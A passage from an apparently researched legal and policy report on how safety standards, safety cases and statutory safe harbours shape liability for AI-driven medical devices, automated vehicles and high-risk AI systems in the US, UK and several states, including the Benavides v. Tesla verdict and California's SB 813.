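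The paper outlines a way to assess risk based on how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. It also suggests testing a device's competence somewhat as medical schools and hospitals test a doctor's, according to the FDA's announcement. The maker would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use.

The paper also considers "master files" for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many devices will depend. In the FDA's existing system, a supplier can put confidential information in a master file for the agency, and a device maker can refer to the file without seeing its contents. A company that builds a diagnostic chatbot on another firm's model could refer to that firm's master file to answer questions about training data the company has never seen.

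The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two-factor approach but asked the FDA to refine it. It also warned that a poorly designed system could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI this fiscal year.

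The FDA's most consequential idea may be to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at first and rely more on monitoring once patients are using it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering this change. A patient injured by a device with 510(k) clearance could still argue in court that the company had not tested it enough. If the FDA applied the same approach to premarket approval, *Riegel* could bar most claims over a device whose safety the agency had accepted on weaker evidence than it used to require.

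## Automated vehicles in the United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which are binding rules from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). No agency approves a new car before sale the way the FDA approves a high-risk medical device. Few of the NHTSA standards deal with driving software, so a driverless taxi could meet all of them and still drive badly. Injured people can sue, and in 2025 a jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a crash involving its driver-assistance software. Britain has instead chosen a system in which the government authorises self-driving vehicles in advance and insurers compensate victims first.

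### How manufacturers certify their own vehicles

The 1966 vehicle safety statute requires each federal standard to be practicable, to meet a safety need and to be "stated in objective terms". In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court took "objective" to mean that a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that the result must be based on instrument readings rather than opinions. The court sent an airbag rule back to NHTSA because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough.

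A manufacturer runs whatever tests it thinks necessary and attaches a label certifying that the vehicle complies. It breaks the law if reasonable care would have shown that the certificate was false. NHTSA buys some vehicles and tests them after they go on sale. It can also order a recall over a safety defect, even in a vehicle that meets every standard.

Recalls matter most for driving software, because the standards mainly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. One of the few standards that test software is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, with an original deadline of September 2029. It requires cars to brake for vehicles and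 pedestrians in track tests at set speeds, which cover only a small part of city driving.

NHTSA now wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and develop tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said a manufacturer should "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In the meantime, the agency has proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive.

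Morrison's aim fits the statute, but certainty has a drawback. NHTSA could test a car in a mock construction zone with every cone in a fixed position, and a company could then adjust its software until the car passed. Real construction zones vary, so the car may still fail in one that looks different.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, in 2020. A company that follows it must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people.

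Suppose a company claims that its driverless taxi is safe around school buses in Phoenix. It would divide this claim into smaller ones, such as that the cameras recognise a stopped bus, that the software then stops the taxi, and that the taxi can still stop if a camera fails. Each needs evidence from simulations, track tests or road data. An assessor looks for cases the company has missed, such as a bus partly hidden by a truck or flashing lights in low sun. The assessor must be independent of the team that built the system, but may work for the same company.

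UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the company has to consider. It does not prescribe a specific road test or set an acceptable crash rate. It requires the company to keep checking the safety case after release. If the safety case assumes that the taxi fails to detect one stopped bus in 10,000 and road data show one in 1,000, the company has to revise the safety case and probably modify the taxi too.

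Companies can't rely on road mileage alone to show that their driverless vehicles are safe. American roads have recently had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless taxis with the same death rate would have a chance of about e^(−1.2*n*/100,000,000) of driving *n* miles without a death, which falls to 5% at roughly 250 million miles. The fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death before the company could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as the average. A major software update along the way would weaken the result, because the earlier miles were driven with different software.

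The main danger of a safety case is that its authors want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An independent assessor can reduce this problem, though less so if the assessor depends on the authors' employer for promotion.

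### The federal bills

No federal rule requires a safety case. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would review participants' safety cases. Two bills in Congress would make safety cases compulsory.

The SELF DRIVE Act uses definitions from SAE International, an engineering association that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The bill would apply to Levels 3 to 5, at which the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 3 system may prompt a human to take over, while Levels 4 and 5 need no human to do so. The bill excludes Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that NHTSA would have to write a safety standard "very different from any of its predecessors".

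*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) is the most detailed version. It would bar manufacturers from selling an automated vehicle without a safety case that covers the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can operate, the hazard analysis and the test results. Manufacturers would have to explain how the system detects pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles, and how it obeys traffic law. Each version of the driving system would need its own safety case.

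Under the amendment, the manufacturer would choose the "acceptance criteria" for judging its own system and would have to show NHTSA the safety case only on request. Smart Cities Dive reported that manufacturers would also have certified their own safety cases under an earlier draft. The amendment makes optional some things that UL 4600 treats as central, including how the company monitors vehicles in use and checks software changes before release. A manufacturer that prepares a safety case would be protected from state laws that ban the sale of its vehicles.

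The same amendment would require companies to report crashes and, every three months, the number of miles their systems had driven. These reports may be more useful to outsiders than the safety cases, because outsiders need both figures to compare companies' crash rates.

A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to Congress Docket (2026). In May, the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill that also covers automated trucks. The bill would require a safety case showing that an automated truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite that title, the full House has not passed the bill. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in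 2027*, considered a vote unlikely before the new Congress begins in January, when all unfinished bills expire.

### Injury claims after *Geier* and *Williamson*

The vehicle safety statute stops states from setting their own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. But another clause provides that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Injured people can therefore argue that a careful manufacturer would have done more than the federal minimum. The Supreme Court decided how far the clause protects these claims in two cases about seat restraints.

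*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) concerned Alexis Geier, who was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda hit a tree. She argued that the car should have had a driver's airbag. The federal standard at the time required automatic restraints in only some of each manufacturer's new cars, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices. The Court ruled against her five to four. It held that the clause generally preserves injury claims, but not those that conflict with the purpose of a federal standard. The government had deliberately sought a mix of devices, partly to learn which worked best and partly because it feared that the public would reject airbags. A legal duty to install airbags in every car would have defeated that plan.

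In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a woman died in a minivan crash while sitting in a rear aisle seat that had only a lap belt. The federal standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat. Mazda argued that the family's claim would remove this choice, as Geier's would have done. The Court rejected this argument without dissent. The government had allowed lap belts mainly because lap-and-shoulder belts cost more, and it had no wider purpose that depended on manufacturers having a choice. Almost every safety standard reflects some judgment about cost, so blocking claims on that basis alone would have made the liability clause nearly meaningless.

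Suppose NHTSA adopts a standard that lets robotaxis detect pedestrians with cameras alone or with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A camera-only taxi then hits a child at night, and her parents argue that it should have had lidar. NHTSA's published reasons for allowing both options could decide the case. If it allowed both because it wanted companies to try different sensors, the company could rely on *Geier*. If it did so only because it thought lidar too expensive to require, *Williamson* would favour the parents.

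Few federal standards currently cover driving software, so a claim rarely conflicts with one. The absence of a rule does not normally mean that the federal government has decided to let companies do as they like. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a claim that a boat engine should have had a propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to. Vehicle makers also lack the kind of federal approval of a specific design that protected the manufacturer in *Riegel*.

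The SELF DRIVE amendment repeats the clause that preserves injury claims. Under *Geier*, such a clause doesn't fully protect claims that conflict with federal law, but a manufacturer would struggle to show that a claim conflicts with a safety case that the manufacturer wrote and NHTSA might never have read.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it, and the SELF DRIVE Act would not cover it. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while he bent to look for the phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

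Her family and Angulo argued that Autopilot had three design defects: drivers could turn it on outside the roads it was meant for, it monitored their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and its emergency braking did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla blamed McGee. Blaming the driver had succeeded in an earlier trial, where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* (2025), but this time the victims were bystanders. Judge Beth Bloom sent the main design claims to a jury.

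In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

Standards were an important part of Tesla's defence. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the car met or exceeded all industry standards, including SAE standards that NHTSA had endorsed, and that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the claimants' experts wanted. It also argued that McGee had overridden the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The argument about other cars resembles the tugboat owners' defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, and the jury was likewise free to reject it.

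Florida law presumes that a product is free of defects if it met a relevant government standard that the manufacturer had to meet in order to sell it. A voluntary SAE standard doesn't qualify, even if NHTSA endorses it.

Tesla had a better argument on punitive damages, which in Florida require something close to a conscious disregard for life. A company that follows a recognised standard has some reason to believe it is acting properly. Tesla cited a 1986 case in which Florida's Supreme Court rejected punitive damages against Chrysler, largely because the car had met the federal performance standard. Tesla asked the judge to tell jurors that compliance with industry standards ruled out punitive damages, and she refused. Her refusal seems right in principle, because a company can follow a standard while knowing about a danger the standard does not cover. But an appeal court may read Florida's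 cases differently.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation.

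The possible reduction depends on how the court reads a Florida law that limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded". If the word covers only Tesla's share, as Tesla argues, the limit is $127.71 million and the total falls to about $170 million. If it covers the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the verdict can stand. A bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in a Florida Senate committee in March.

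### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an approval that the United States lacks. A vehicle sold in Britain already needs type approval, in which an authority checks its design against technical rules. To count legally as self-driving, it will also need authorisation from the government, which must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive "safely and legally" without a human watching the road.

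The government has to judge this against a statement of safety principles, which it must write and put before Parliament. The Act's benchmark for those principles is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It's also harder to measure, because accident statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

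Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must have a good reputation and enough money, and is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the legal standard, including after updates. If the vehicle starts to break traffic rules, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. The company and its responsible managers can also be prosecuted for giving the government false safety information or withholding safety information. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when the vehicle gives a proper warning. Vehicles that don't need a person in charge on board will also need a licensed operator.

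The Act does not make UL 4600 or any other private standard compulsory, and following one does not create a presumption that a vehicle is safe enough. A company could still use a safety case to persuade the government that its vehicle is safe enough. BSI already publishes a specification, PAS 1881, for the safety cases that companies prepare before road trials in Britain.

Compensation falls under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the 2024 Act adapts to the new authorisation scheme. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person. In the lidar example, the child's family would have to show that the taxi caused her injuries while driving itself, but not that its software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer could reduce the payment if the child was partly at fault.

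The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else legally responsible. The taxi's safety case, test results and compliance with standards become relevant at that stage, much as they would in an American lawsuit. But an insurer with its own experts has to argue about them, and the family doesn't have to wait for the result.

These insurance rules would not have applied to a crash like McGee's, because Autopilot needs a human to watch the road. In Britain the victims would normally have claimed from the driver's ordinary insurer. If a vehicle is not authorised as self-driving, the 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market it in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. The claimants in *Benavides* made a similar complaint about the name "Autopilot".

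Most of this system is not yet running. The government sought evidence on the safety principles in 2025 and on the wider rules from December 2025. It aims to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward a separate permit scheme for taxi-like and bus-like services, with the first pilots planned from spring 2026. These permits let companies carry paying passengers without a driver before the authorisation scheme begins.

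### The UN rules

Britain's technical rules depend partly on a United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply one of these regulations accept each other's type approvals under it. Britain and the EU take part in the agreement, but the United States does not, because its manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The forum adopted its first binding regulation on Level 3 driving, Regulation 157, in 2020. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h. An amendment in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. The regulation does not cover robotaxis in cities.

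In January 2026 a UN working group agreed drafts of much broader rules for automated driving and sent them to the forum for a vote in June. The drafts combine evidence from an audit of how the company manages safety, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring after release. In countries that use type approval, an authority would check this evidence before the vehicle went on sale.

The working group also prepared a parallel text under a 1998 agreement that the United States has joined. A country that votes for such a text must consider adopting it but doesn't have to. To adopt this one, NHTSA would have to state the requirements in objective terms, which would be much easier for a track test than for a judgment about whether a safety case is convincing.

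## Colorado's repealed defence and the state safe harbours that remain

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It protected companies that followed the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but no company used the protection. Legislators delayed the law, xAI challenged it in court, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower one that mentions neither standard. Texas, Utah and Ohio still protect companies that follow a standard or a written policy. Of these laws, only Ohio's, which deals with data breaches, can defeat a lawsuit by the people harmed.

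### How the 2024 Act rewarded compliance

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required the developers that build these systems and the deployers that use them to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". This term means unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of traits such as age, race or sex.

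A company can rarely be sure how much care a court will consider reasonable. For enforcement actions, the Act therefore created "a rebuttable presumption that a developer used reasonable care" if the developer "complied with this section and any additional requirements" in the attorney general's rules. Deployers had the same presumption under their own section.

The presumption depended on the Act's own requirements rather than an outside standard. A developer had to give its customers information about training data, testing and known limitations, and publish a summary of its high-risk systems. If it learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers. A deployer needed a risk management programme, yearly impact assessments and notices to the people affected. Standards mattered only for the risk management programme, which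 had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. A deployer with a reasonable programme could still lose the presumption by failing to send the notices.

The Act's affirmative defence relied on standards directly. It was available to a company that "discovers and cures a violation" through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. The company also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" one of the following:

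- "the latest version" of the NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001;
- another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act;
- a framework that the attorney general had designated.

Read literally, the first option required a company to follow both documents. The drafters may not have intended this, because they used "or" when listing the same two documents in the rule on risk management programmes. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also describes the defence as requiring compliance with a single framework. But the company had to prove every condition, so relying on an ISO certificate alone would have been risky.

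Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and its presumption and defence applied "only to an enforcement action brought by the attorney general". A rejected job applicant could still sue under existing discrimination law, and the court would not presume that the company had been careful.

Some companies that another regulator already oversaw had stronger protection. The Act did not apply to systems that a federal agency had approved or cleared, so the skin-cancer software would have been exempt after FDA clearance. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms counted as fully compliant.

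### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but criticised its "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session or in a special session that August, so they only delayed it to 30 June 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law with Further Changes Anticipated*, 2025). Polis then convened a working group that included companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. The group proposed a replacement in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word.

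xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including one that the Act forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, objecting that the Act made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. On 27 April, at the parties' request, the court temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the Act, without deciding whether it was constitutional.

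Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, said he may have been a little ahead of his time with the original (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). Under the new law, a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and let them correct wrong data. It must also offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The new law does not impose a duty of reasonable care or require risk management programmes or impact assessments.

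Once the duty of care was gone, a presumption of reasonable care had no purpose. Legislators could have kept the affirmative defence, because a company can still break the new law, but it would have suited that law poorly. A company either sends a notice on time or does not, and following the NIST framework has little to do with that. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) makes a similar argument, contrasting the new law's "bright-line rules" with "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks".

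A cure period replaces the defence, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, he must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. He doesn't have to wait if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the cure period provision expires in 2030. The cure period gives companies less reason to look for problems than the old defence did, because a company had to find the violation itself to use the defence but can now wait for the attorney general's notice.

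*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements and still doesn't let individuals sue under it. Goodwin expects many companies to keep testing anyway. People can still bring discrimination claims under other laws, and complying with the new law is not a defence to those claims. The new law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and voids contracts that would shift this liability from one to the other.

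The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 Act and its defences have formally applied since 30 June 2026. They have had no practical effect because the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the Act over the summer (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026)) and the court order still binds him. The order also covers the replacement law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI must file within 28 days of the state's final rules. Enforcement will therefore probably start well after 1 January, if it starts at all. In July the Federal Trade Commission suggested that federal law might preempt even the narrower replacement law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

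### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. Arnold & Porter note that a discrimination case requires both intent and an adverse outcome. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes Texas's defence. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through feedback, testing, state-agency guidelines or a risk review, provided that it "substantially complies" with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The statute gives NIST's generative AI supplement as an example. The framework condition most naturally applies only to the risk review. On that reading, a company that finds a violation through testing or feedback does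 not need a framework.

The Texas defence is also easier to meet because the company only has to discover the violation, whereas Colorado's required a cure as well. Under a separate Texas provision, a company has 60 days after a notice from the attorney general to correct the violation, document the correction and change its policies to "reasonably prevent further violations". If it does not, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation. The penalty for an incurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000. Texas also does not hold a company responsible when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way.

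### A hiring company in Colorado and Texas

Suppose a company sells employers in Denver and Dallas software that ranks job applicants. It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and keeps records showing how it follows the NIST framework. An employer uses the company's feedback form to report that the software seems to rank older applicants lower. The company tests the software, confirms the problem and retrains the model. Six months after the report, the attorneys general of both states open investigations.

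If Colorado were enforcing its 2024 Act, the company would first try to use the presumption of reasonable care. It would have to show that it had met all the requirements for developers, including reporting the problem to the attorney general and its customers within 90 days. If it reported after four months, it would lose the presumption, and the late report would itself be a violation. If it reported on time, the attorney general would need evidence of carelessness, such as an email showing that engineers had known about the problem for a year.

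The company could also raise the affirmative defence, because it learned of the bias from feedback it had encouraged. Its certificate would help only if the certified management system covered the hiring software. NIST does not certify companies, so the company would have to prove from its own records that it followed the framework. The two sides might also disagree about whether it had cured the violation, because the Act did not define a cure. Retraining the model would protect future applicants, but the attorney general could argue that the company should also have helped employers reconsider applicants the old version had ranked too low.

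The company would probably not need a defence in Texas, because nobody at the company wanted the software to disfavour older people, and unequal results alone do not prove intent to discriminate. The certificate would matter little, except as some evidence that the company was trying to avoid discrimination.

The Texas defence seems most useful in unusual cases. If managers had deliberately designed the software to reject older people, they could hardly claim to have discovered this through testing. But if one engineer had done it secretly and testing revealed it, the company could use the defence.

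An older applicant who was turned down for a job could sue the employer, and perhaps the software company, under age discrimination law. Neither state's AI law would give the company a defence. Her lawyer would want the company's test results, which show that the software treated older people worse.

### Utah's defence for mental health chatbots

A 2025 Utah law requires companies that offer mental health chatbots to make clear to users that the chatbot is not human, among other duties. The state's consumer protection division enforces these duties, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and individuals cannot sue under the law (MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*).

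To use the law's affirmative defence, a company must write its own policy on subjects the legislature chose, file it with the state and be following it at the time of the alleged violation. The defence does not refer to any AI standard. The policy must state the chatbot's purpose, abilities and limits. It must also describe how licensed therapists take part in developing the chatbot and how the company tests that it poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed professional. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), the company must also keep records of the underlying models, the training data and its continuing work on accuracy and safety.

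According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, Utah's defence for mental health chatbots applies to actions under two subsections of the state's professional licensing law, so it mainly protects a company accused of practising therapy without a licence. Lawyers and legislators have made it sound broader. Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* refers to a defence in "an administrative or civil action alleging a violation". The summary at the start of the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) mentions "rebuttable presumptions", although the section itself creates an affirmative defence.

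If a teenager harmed himself after using such a chatbot, the defence would not stop his parents from suing for negligence, and either side could use the policy as evidence.

Utah has a separate safe harbour for generative AI, which protects a company from penalties under the state's disclosure rules if its system clearly discloses to consumers that it is AI. This condition is easy to check, but it does not address whether the system is safe.

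### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, is the older model for such laws. If customers sue a company for failing to protect their personal information from a data breach, the company has an affirmative defence if it had a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. These include NIST's cybersecurity framework, the ISO/IEC 27000 series and a list of security controls from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The size of the programme can depend on the company's size and resources and on how sensitive the data are. When a framework changes, companies have a year to adopt the new version.

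| Law | What the company must show | Where the protection applies |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024, presumption | Compliance with the Act's own requirements | Actions by the attorney general (repealed from January 2027) |
| Colorado 2024, defence | It found and cured the violation, and followed the named standards or an accepted alternative | Actions by the attorney general (repealed from January 2027) |
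| Texas | It discovered the violation in a listed way, in some cases while following a framework | Actions by the attorney general |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | It filed a policy, followed it and kept records | Actions under the professional licensing law |
| Ohio | Its security programme reasonably conformed to a listed framework | Private tort claims over data breaches |

There is little evidence that Ohio's defence works. No prominent court decision appears to have depended on it in eight years, and there seems to be no rigorous study of whether it led companies to improve their security. Several other states have passed similar laws, but their popularity with legislators is not evidence that they prevent breaches.

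The defence may have so little history in court for several reasons. Many data breach cases settle, or fail because customers can't show that the breach harmed them. A company that relies on the defence has to open its security records and prove that its programme conformed to the framework, so it may have to pay for much of a lawsuit before the defence helps. The defence also covers only tort claims such as negligence, so customers can avoid it by suing for breach of contract.

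The effect on companies' behaviour would be hard to measure even with good data. Many large companies already follow these frameworks because customers and insurers expect them to. A useful study would compare small companies in Ohio with similar ones in neighbouring states before and after 2018. Without such a study, legislators who copy the Ohio model for AI are relying mostly on a plausible theory.

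### Certainty, paperwork and weak standards

Companies want safe harbours so that they know in advance what they must do. In October 2026 Colorado's attorney general tried to reassure them about the new law by promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a promise does not bind future decisions and gives businesses "nothing concrete to plan against". He asked the state either to give companies at least a year to comply after the final rules or to write the policy into the rules, along with a chance to correct violations. He is right that a rule protects companies better than a promise, particularly since a later attorney general may have different priorities.

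However, the safe harbours don't give companies much certainty. A company cannot know that it "substantially complies" or "reasonably conforms" until a court agrees, and the NIST framework sets no threshold for conformity. Colorado's new notice duties probably give companies more certainty than the old defence did, because a company can check whether it sent a notice.

A better argument for safe harbours is that they can encourage companies to test their software for bias. Testing may produce evidence against the company, as it did for the hiring company, so a cautious lawyer might advise against it. Colorado's old defence reduced this problem by rewarding companies for finding and fixing violations. But it gave no protection against private lawsuits, so a company worried mainly about those would still have had a reason not to test.

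Critics worry that safe harbours reward companies for paperwork. A company can follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 closely and still sell biased software. This criticism is weaker against Colorado's defence, which required the company to fix the violation, and Utah's, which requires the company to have followed its own policy. It is stronger against Ohio's, because a company can use that defence after a breach without showing that its security worked. In 2024 Florida's governor vetoed a similar cybersecurity bill, arguing that it would encourage companies to do only the minimum.

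The argument for Ohio's approach is that a careful company should win a negligence case anyway. The main change is that the legislature, through its list of frameworks, decides what counts as careful instead of a jury. That is a reasonable trade if the frameworks are good. But if they omit a cheap and important precaution, customers bear the loss, and the court can't correct the omission as Judge Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

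A safe harbour can also keep a weak standard in use, because companies that already have protection gain little legally from doing more. Colorado tried to keep its law current by referring to "the latest version" of the NIST framework, but this meant accepting future changes without knowing what they would be. Unlike other frameworks, the NIST framework did not have to be at least as strict as the Act, so the defence would have become easier to meet if NIST had weakened it. NIST's draft successor to the framework has a different name, so companies might have argued about whether it was a new version or a different document.

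Arnold & Porter report that Connecticut's 2026 law lets courts treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in employment discrimination cases. A company can get credit for testing the system itself, but the court can decide how good the tests were and whether the company acted on the results. This gives companies less protection and less certainty than a complete defence. It seems the better choice for AI while the available standards mostly cover processes rather than results.

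## California's law on independent verification

Colorado's repealed defence applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, proposed a bill, SB 813, that would have given much stronger protection. People injured by an AI system would usually have lost in court if a private verifier had certified it. Trial lawyers and business groups opposed the bill, and by January 2026 the protection had been removed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how to approve and supervise independent verification organisations (IVOs), and it makes an audit only one piece of evidence in an injury case.

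### The idea behind IVOs

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government has approved to assess AI systems. The government supervises IVOs but lets them choose and update the tests. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements in a statute could become obsolete before they took effect.

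The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records that Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, compared IVOs to the bodies behind American accounting standards and NIST's cybersecurity framework. The comparison is inexact because early versions of the bill would have let the same private body write the requirements, test systems against them and issue the certificates. The accounting board writes rules that separate firms use to audit companies, and NIST does not certify anyone.

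### How the protection disappeared

SB 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep their records, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By late March 2025 McNerney had replaced that text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Certification would be an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct.

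The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a critical staff analysis, called this "near total immunity". The defence would have protected both the developer and any company that used the system. In the committee's example, a company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends its cars onto public streets anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and her family cannot recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee also warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make the harm look intentional.

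The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, argued that a company could already use its compliance with sound standards to show in court that it had been careful. The group said injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards were poor. A coalition of technology and children's groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down an airliner. The coalition said the drone's developer would escape liability as long as the drone had a certificate and the developer had not intended the crash.

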